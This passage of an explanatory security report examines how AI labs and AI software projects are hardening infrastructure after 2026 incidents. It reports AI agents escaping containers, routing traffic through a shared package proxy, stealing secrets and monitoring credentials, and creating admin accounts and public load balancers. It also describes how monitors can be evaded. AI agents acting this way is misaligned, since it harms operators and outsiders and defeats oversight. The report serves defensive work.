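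An incident at OpenAI is evidence that strong isolation should cover supporting services as well as the code under test. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the host machine. The next day, the company required microVMs for all workloads in that research environment. The container held the package proxy, not a test, so a rule that covered only the code under test would not have applied to it.

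Each microVM needs memory for its own kernel, and giving it access to a GPU takes extra work. OpenAI has not published how the change affected its researchers' work.

A disposable worker handles one job on a fresh machine, which the operator then deletes. Deleting the machine would have stopped the researchers who left a program on PyTorch's reused runner to wait for more privileged jobs, and it would have removed the agents' remote-control script from Hugging Face's workers. It would not have protected the keys on those workers, because the first malicious dataset returned them within about three minutes.

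Fresh machines are slower because they have to fetch their software again. Teams often speed them up with a shared cache, but the cache reconnects the jobs that the fresh machines were meant to separate. The Ultralytics attacker moved between jobs through such a cache.

### Denying egress, including through shared services

Blocking outgoing traffic by default makes it harder for an intruder to fetch malware, receive commands and send out stolen data, though it doesn't stop them from getting in. In test environments, it also protects outsiders from the model. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

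Blocking direct internet connections is not enough if the code can reach another service that has internet access. OpenAI's package proxy provides something close to a before-and-after test. In early July, staff rebuilt the proxy to fix known flaws but left it as a route to the internet. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it then failed, but agents succeeded less than 47 hours after it went back online.

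Attackers can also send traffic through approved destinations, as happened with Hugging Face's own site in July. In the attack on Kestra, the intruder saved stolen data in Kestra's own storage, so that step needed no outside connection.

Even so, simple rules would have interrupted some thefts. For gateways and similar services, Microsoft recommends allowing connections only to the model providers and other services they need, and blocking unusual ports and connections to bare numeric addresses. The altered RAGFlow server sent stolen keys to a numeric address on an unusual port, so both blocks would have applied.

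Blocking outbound traffic probably hinders researchers more than any other control, because they constantly need packages, datasets and documentation. A team can load approved packages in advance or give each test its own proxy, but both arrangements need maintenance. Some tests also become less realistic without internet access, which is why UK AISI had allowed it.

### Keeping keys out of reach and short-lived

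Many of the intruders in these cases immediately looked for keys in environment variables. Microsoft advises operators to keep model providers' keys in a managed secrets service and to give each team its own gateway key with a spending limit. Someone who steals a team's key can then spend only up to that limit, and the operator can revoke the key without disrupting the other teams.

A secrets service helps only if each machine can fetch very few secrets from it. On 19 July OpenAI's agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from such a service, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

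Giving keys short lifetimes limits how long a stolen one is useful. LiteLLM's master key still worked months after it was exposed, and on 9 July OpenAI's package proxy issued agents access tokens that were valid for a year. If LiteLLM's key had expired after a day, the October attacker could have used it only by finding it almost at once.

However, expiry does not help if the attacker can make new credentials. OpenAI describes agents stealing the proxy's signing key, which let them create administrator tokens at will. Signing keys therefore belong on separate hardware that signs requests without revealing the key.

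The main inconvenience for researchers is that tokens can expire before a training run finishes. Software can renew them automatically, but an intruder on the same machine may be able to use the renewal process too.

Some direct evidence supports keeping keys out of reach. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, this practice stopped some attacks on coding agents without disrupting the agents' ordinary work.

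### Authenticating every service

Wiz recommends treating any AI service that is open to the internet without a login as already compromised. Requiring a login is one of the easiest controls to add, and it works for notebook servers, gateways, model servers and training clusters. Its main drawback is inconvenience, for example to a lecturer who wants students to open a notebook without an account. Jupyter requires a login by default, and the small share of Jupyter servers that are open suggests that this default helps.

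A login can also leave part of a service unprotected, as Marimo's did with its terminal. An operator can guard against such gaps by putting the service on a private network, behind a separate server that checks every visitor first. A flaw in one login then doesn't expose the service to the internet.

Connections inside the network also need identity checks. Ray and PyTorch's distributed training accept connections from anyone who can reach them, so an intruder on one machine can run code on the others. As part of the security effort it began in April, Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. This would limit where an intruder could go from the first machine they broke into, though it would not prevent that first break-in.

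### Pinning and delaying packages

Pinning means telling an installer to accept only one exact version of a package. It works best with a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents, because attackers can change what a version label points to, as they did with Trivy. The drawback is that somebody has to review and approve every update.

A delay, or cooldown, makes automatic updates wait until a release has been public for a set time, so that other people can find any malware first. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has offered one since July 2025. The published cases suggest that even a short delay would help. Both malicious LiteLLM releases, the Telnyx package and the malicious Ultralytics versions whose time online is known were gone from PyPI within about 12 hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided them all. The false PyTorch dependency stayed up for about five days, so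 only a longer delay would have avoided it.

The estimate assumes that somebody still finds the malware quickly. A user found the March LiteLLM malware because his machine ran out of memory. If everyone had waited a day before installing it, no user would have found it that way on the first day. Automated scanners examine new packages without waiting, but they miss some attacks.

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. Attackers exploited the Marimo flaw less than ten hours after its announcement, so a server that waited a week to install the fix would have been open to attack for more than six days. Dependabot lets projects set separate delays for large and small updates, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.7 was numbered as a small fix.

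*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines which popular projects adopt or abandon the feature. This helps show whether developers will put up with a delay, but the study does not measure how many attacks the delay prevents.

### Blocking code during installation

Companies can also stop packages from running code while they install. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), only 2.2% of packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, declare installation scripts, which run with all the user's permissions. An average package relies on 79 others, according to the same study. If those are typical, one or two will have a script, and a company that blocks scripts will have to check whether it is needed.

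Python users can block most attacks that run during package installation by accepting only ready-built packages, which do not run a build script. The benefit could be large. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 94.4% of 219 newly discovered malicious packages on PyPI attacked during installation.

In the better-known attacks on AI packages, the March versions of LiteLLM and the false PyTorch dependency, the malware ran only after installation. Blocking code that runs during installation would stop most routine malware on PyPI, but it would not have stopped either of these attacks.

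The same researchers found more than 4,500 malicious packages in mirrors, which are copies of PyPI that other organisations maintain. If a company's package proxy stored a malicious release before PyPI removed it, the proxy may also keep supplying that release to the company's machines until somebody deletes the copy.

### Publishing without stored secrets

Trusted Publishing protects people who install a package by removing the need for its maintainers to keep a long-lived publishing token that attackers could steal. It would have made the March attack on LiteLLM harder, because the compromised scanner stole long-lived credentials. It requires little from a project beyond the initial setup.

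It did not prevent the October attack, in which the intruder controlled the official pipeline. Maintainers therefore also need an approval step that the pipeline cannot complete on its own. LiteLLM had one but had relaxed it to publish fixes faster. This suggests that controls that slow people down are most likely to lapse when a team is busy.

### Watching for odd processes

A gateway passes requests to models and rarely has a reason to start a command line. In the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the earliest strong sign of the attack was the gateway starting one. Wiz recommends monitoring for this behavior because the method works whichever flaw the attacker used to get in.

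The method misses some attacks. The intruder in RAGFlow altered the application, so the code that stole new keys ran inside an expected process. Monitoring is also much harder on notebooks, build runners and test environments, where starting a command line is normal.

Elastic compared its detection rules with public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and found many that matched the agents' behaviour. It presents the matches as a checklist and does not claim complete coverage. Testing the rules would require running the attack against them and counting false alarms during normal activity. Elastic, Microsoft and Wiz all sell monitoring products.

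The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday, and, as noze explains, the security alerts did not get the priority they needed. Hugging Face says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also advises companies to have a capable AI model ready on their own machines before an incident, because commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

### OpenAI's plan of action

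OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, since agents may find a single mistake in an otherwise sound system. Its plan covers the network, sandboxes, monitoring, the ability to stop a run, and changes to how it trains models.

OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads any internet access, including through another system. They can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. This restriction matters because in May agents used an earlier web service to write to Hugging Face and set up a proxy there. OpenAI still allows live fetching for other research, case by case.

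High-risk or untrusted code must run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created public load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal machines.

OpenAI is expanding the monitors that read models' reasoning and actions, and aims eventually to cover every workload where a model can use tools. It is also adding tripwires, decoys meant to expose an intruder who touches them, and building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses.

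The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If on-call staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and a tool to stop every test of a given kind across the company.

On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read the 956 secrets, took over a machine and created an administrator account. Under the new limits, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

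The rule about pausing may matter even more than the speed of the alert, because a faster alert would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the July activity in time. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded and revised those monitors after studying the incident. It has not published their false alarm rate, and each false alarm could interrupt legitimate research. The plan has no published results yet, and parts of it are still in development.

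### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, and says it follows them too.

By default, a cyber test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The tester checks this setup before every evaluation. This rule has the clearest support, because such a check would have found the open connection at Irregular. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the test's limits.

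Before the real test, testers can have the model examine the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They supervise the trial closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The trial could reveal a flaw like those in OpenAI's proxy. But a few failed attempts are weak evidence of what will happen over thousands of runs, so Anthropic recommends testing at length. A newer model may also find an escape route that an older one missed.

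**Tasks that have a solution.** The tester confirms that each task is possible and that its target is online. Judging by OpenAI's figures, a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the agents' message board. This doesn't prove that removing impossible tasks would have prevented the break-in, because harder tasks also kept agents working longer. The rule may also lead testers to discard useful tasks, since a task that no model has solved may still be possible and may be the best measure of a new model's abilities. Testers need a worked solution to tell such a task from an impossible one.

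**Scope stated as instructions.** Prompts list the allowed targets and actions, and instruct the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. At Irregular, Claude was falsely told that it had no access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open. But it only works if the model obeys, so it can't replace sealing the sandbox.

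**Live monitoring.** A monitor with access to the test's scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks out-of-bounds actions before they happen. Previously, Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the tests, too late to prevent harm.

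Monitoring during training carries an extra risk that a model could learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding this, but gives no measure of how well that works.

The changes interrupted research. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of pre-release models until the rules were in place, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some of those environments were still paused, pending a manual review or a better classifier.

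### Three layers and one shared service

The independent controls that OpenAI emphasizes are useful because their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose a sandbox, a firewall and a monitor each fail to stop one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one attack in a million.

Now suppose the sandbox can reach a shared service with internet access, and an attacker can always use that service to get past both the sandbox and the firewall. Only the monitor is left, so the attack succeeds once in 100 trials. The risk is 10,000 times as high, even though the company still has three controls.

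Even a bypass that rarely works can account for most of the risk. If the attacker can use the shared service in one trial in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,900, or about 100 times the risk without the bypass.

The difference is large when a company runs many tests. In 10,000 independent trials, a one-in-a-million risk gives about a 1% chance of an escape, while a one-in-100 risk gives about 100 escapes. These figures are invented, and real failures are seldom independent, especially when one agent can tell others what it found. But the calculation shows why finding a shared route can be worth more than adding another layer. It also supports Horatau's criticism of OpenAI's shared proxy.

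### Which control would have come first

The table lists documented intrusions and, for each, the control that would probably have stopped it earliest. The last column is inferred, since nobody reran these attacks with the control in place.

| Intrusion | How it began | Earliest control (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test environment, July 2026 | Flaws in a shared package proxy | No route from tests to a service with internet access |
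| Hugging Face, July 2026 | File references and templates in uploaded datasets | A loader that treats configurations only as data |
| Break-ins during tests at Irregular | A connection left open by mistake | A check that the sandbox is sealed |
| Actions outside UK AISI's test, July 2026 | Internet access given on purpose | Live monitoring that ends the run |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A poisoned scanner on the build runner | Pinning the scanner by its fingerprint |
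| Mercor, March 2026 | The poisoned LiteLLM package | A one-day delay on new releases |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A master key that nobody cancelled | A key that expires within a day |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | A build process that ran outsiders' text | Running outsiders' proposals without the project's permissions |
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | An unregistered package name | Fetching internal packages only from the company's own server |
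| LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra servers, 2026 | Interfaces open to the internet | A private network with a separate login |
| Marimo server, May 2026 | A terminal that skipped the login | A private network with a separate login |

Hindsight makes every control in the last column look better than it would have beforehand. A defender who knows how the attacker got in can always name a control that would have blocked that route, but the attacker might then have tried another route, as the agents at OpenAI did within days of the first repairs.

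A control that acts later in an attack can be more useful than one that acts earlier. At Hugging Face, a safer loader would have stopped both techniques that gave the agents their foothold. Removing the production keys from the workers would have taken effect later in the attack, but it would also have limited the damage from a flaw that nobody had found yet.

### Controlled comparisons

Very few studies have tested the same attack with and without a security control. Isbarov and colleagues did so for coding agents on build runners, and the studies of model scanners measured missed attacks and false alarms.

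OpenAI saw far fewer attacks on infrastructure when it used its product harness and instructions. But it changed both at once, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

ExploitGym also tested the standard protections built into programs and operating systems, and models solved far fewer tasks with these turned on. The protections probably explain much of the drop, but the researchers retested only tasks that each model had already solved. Because a model may fail on a second attempt by chance, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the protections' effect.

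None of these comparisons counted intrusions at working companies, and a study that did would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of companies suffer an intrusion through their AI systems each year and a control halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies with the control and as many without it for a year.

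Replaying old attacks takes fewer resources. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious packages, covering 41 releases between 2018 and 2026. Researchers can use the collection to check what warning signs each release carried and how long it stayed available. They must rely on published accounts for some of this because the registries have deleted the packages. Only two of the 12 attacks were on PyPI, the registry AI developers use most, so the collection provides little evidence about it.
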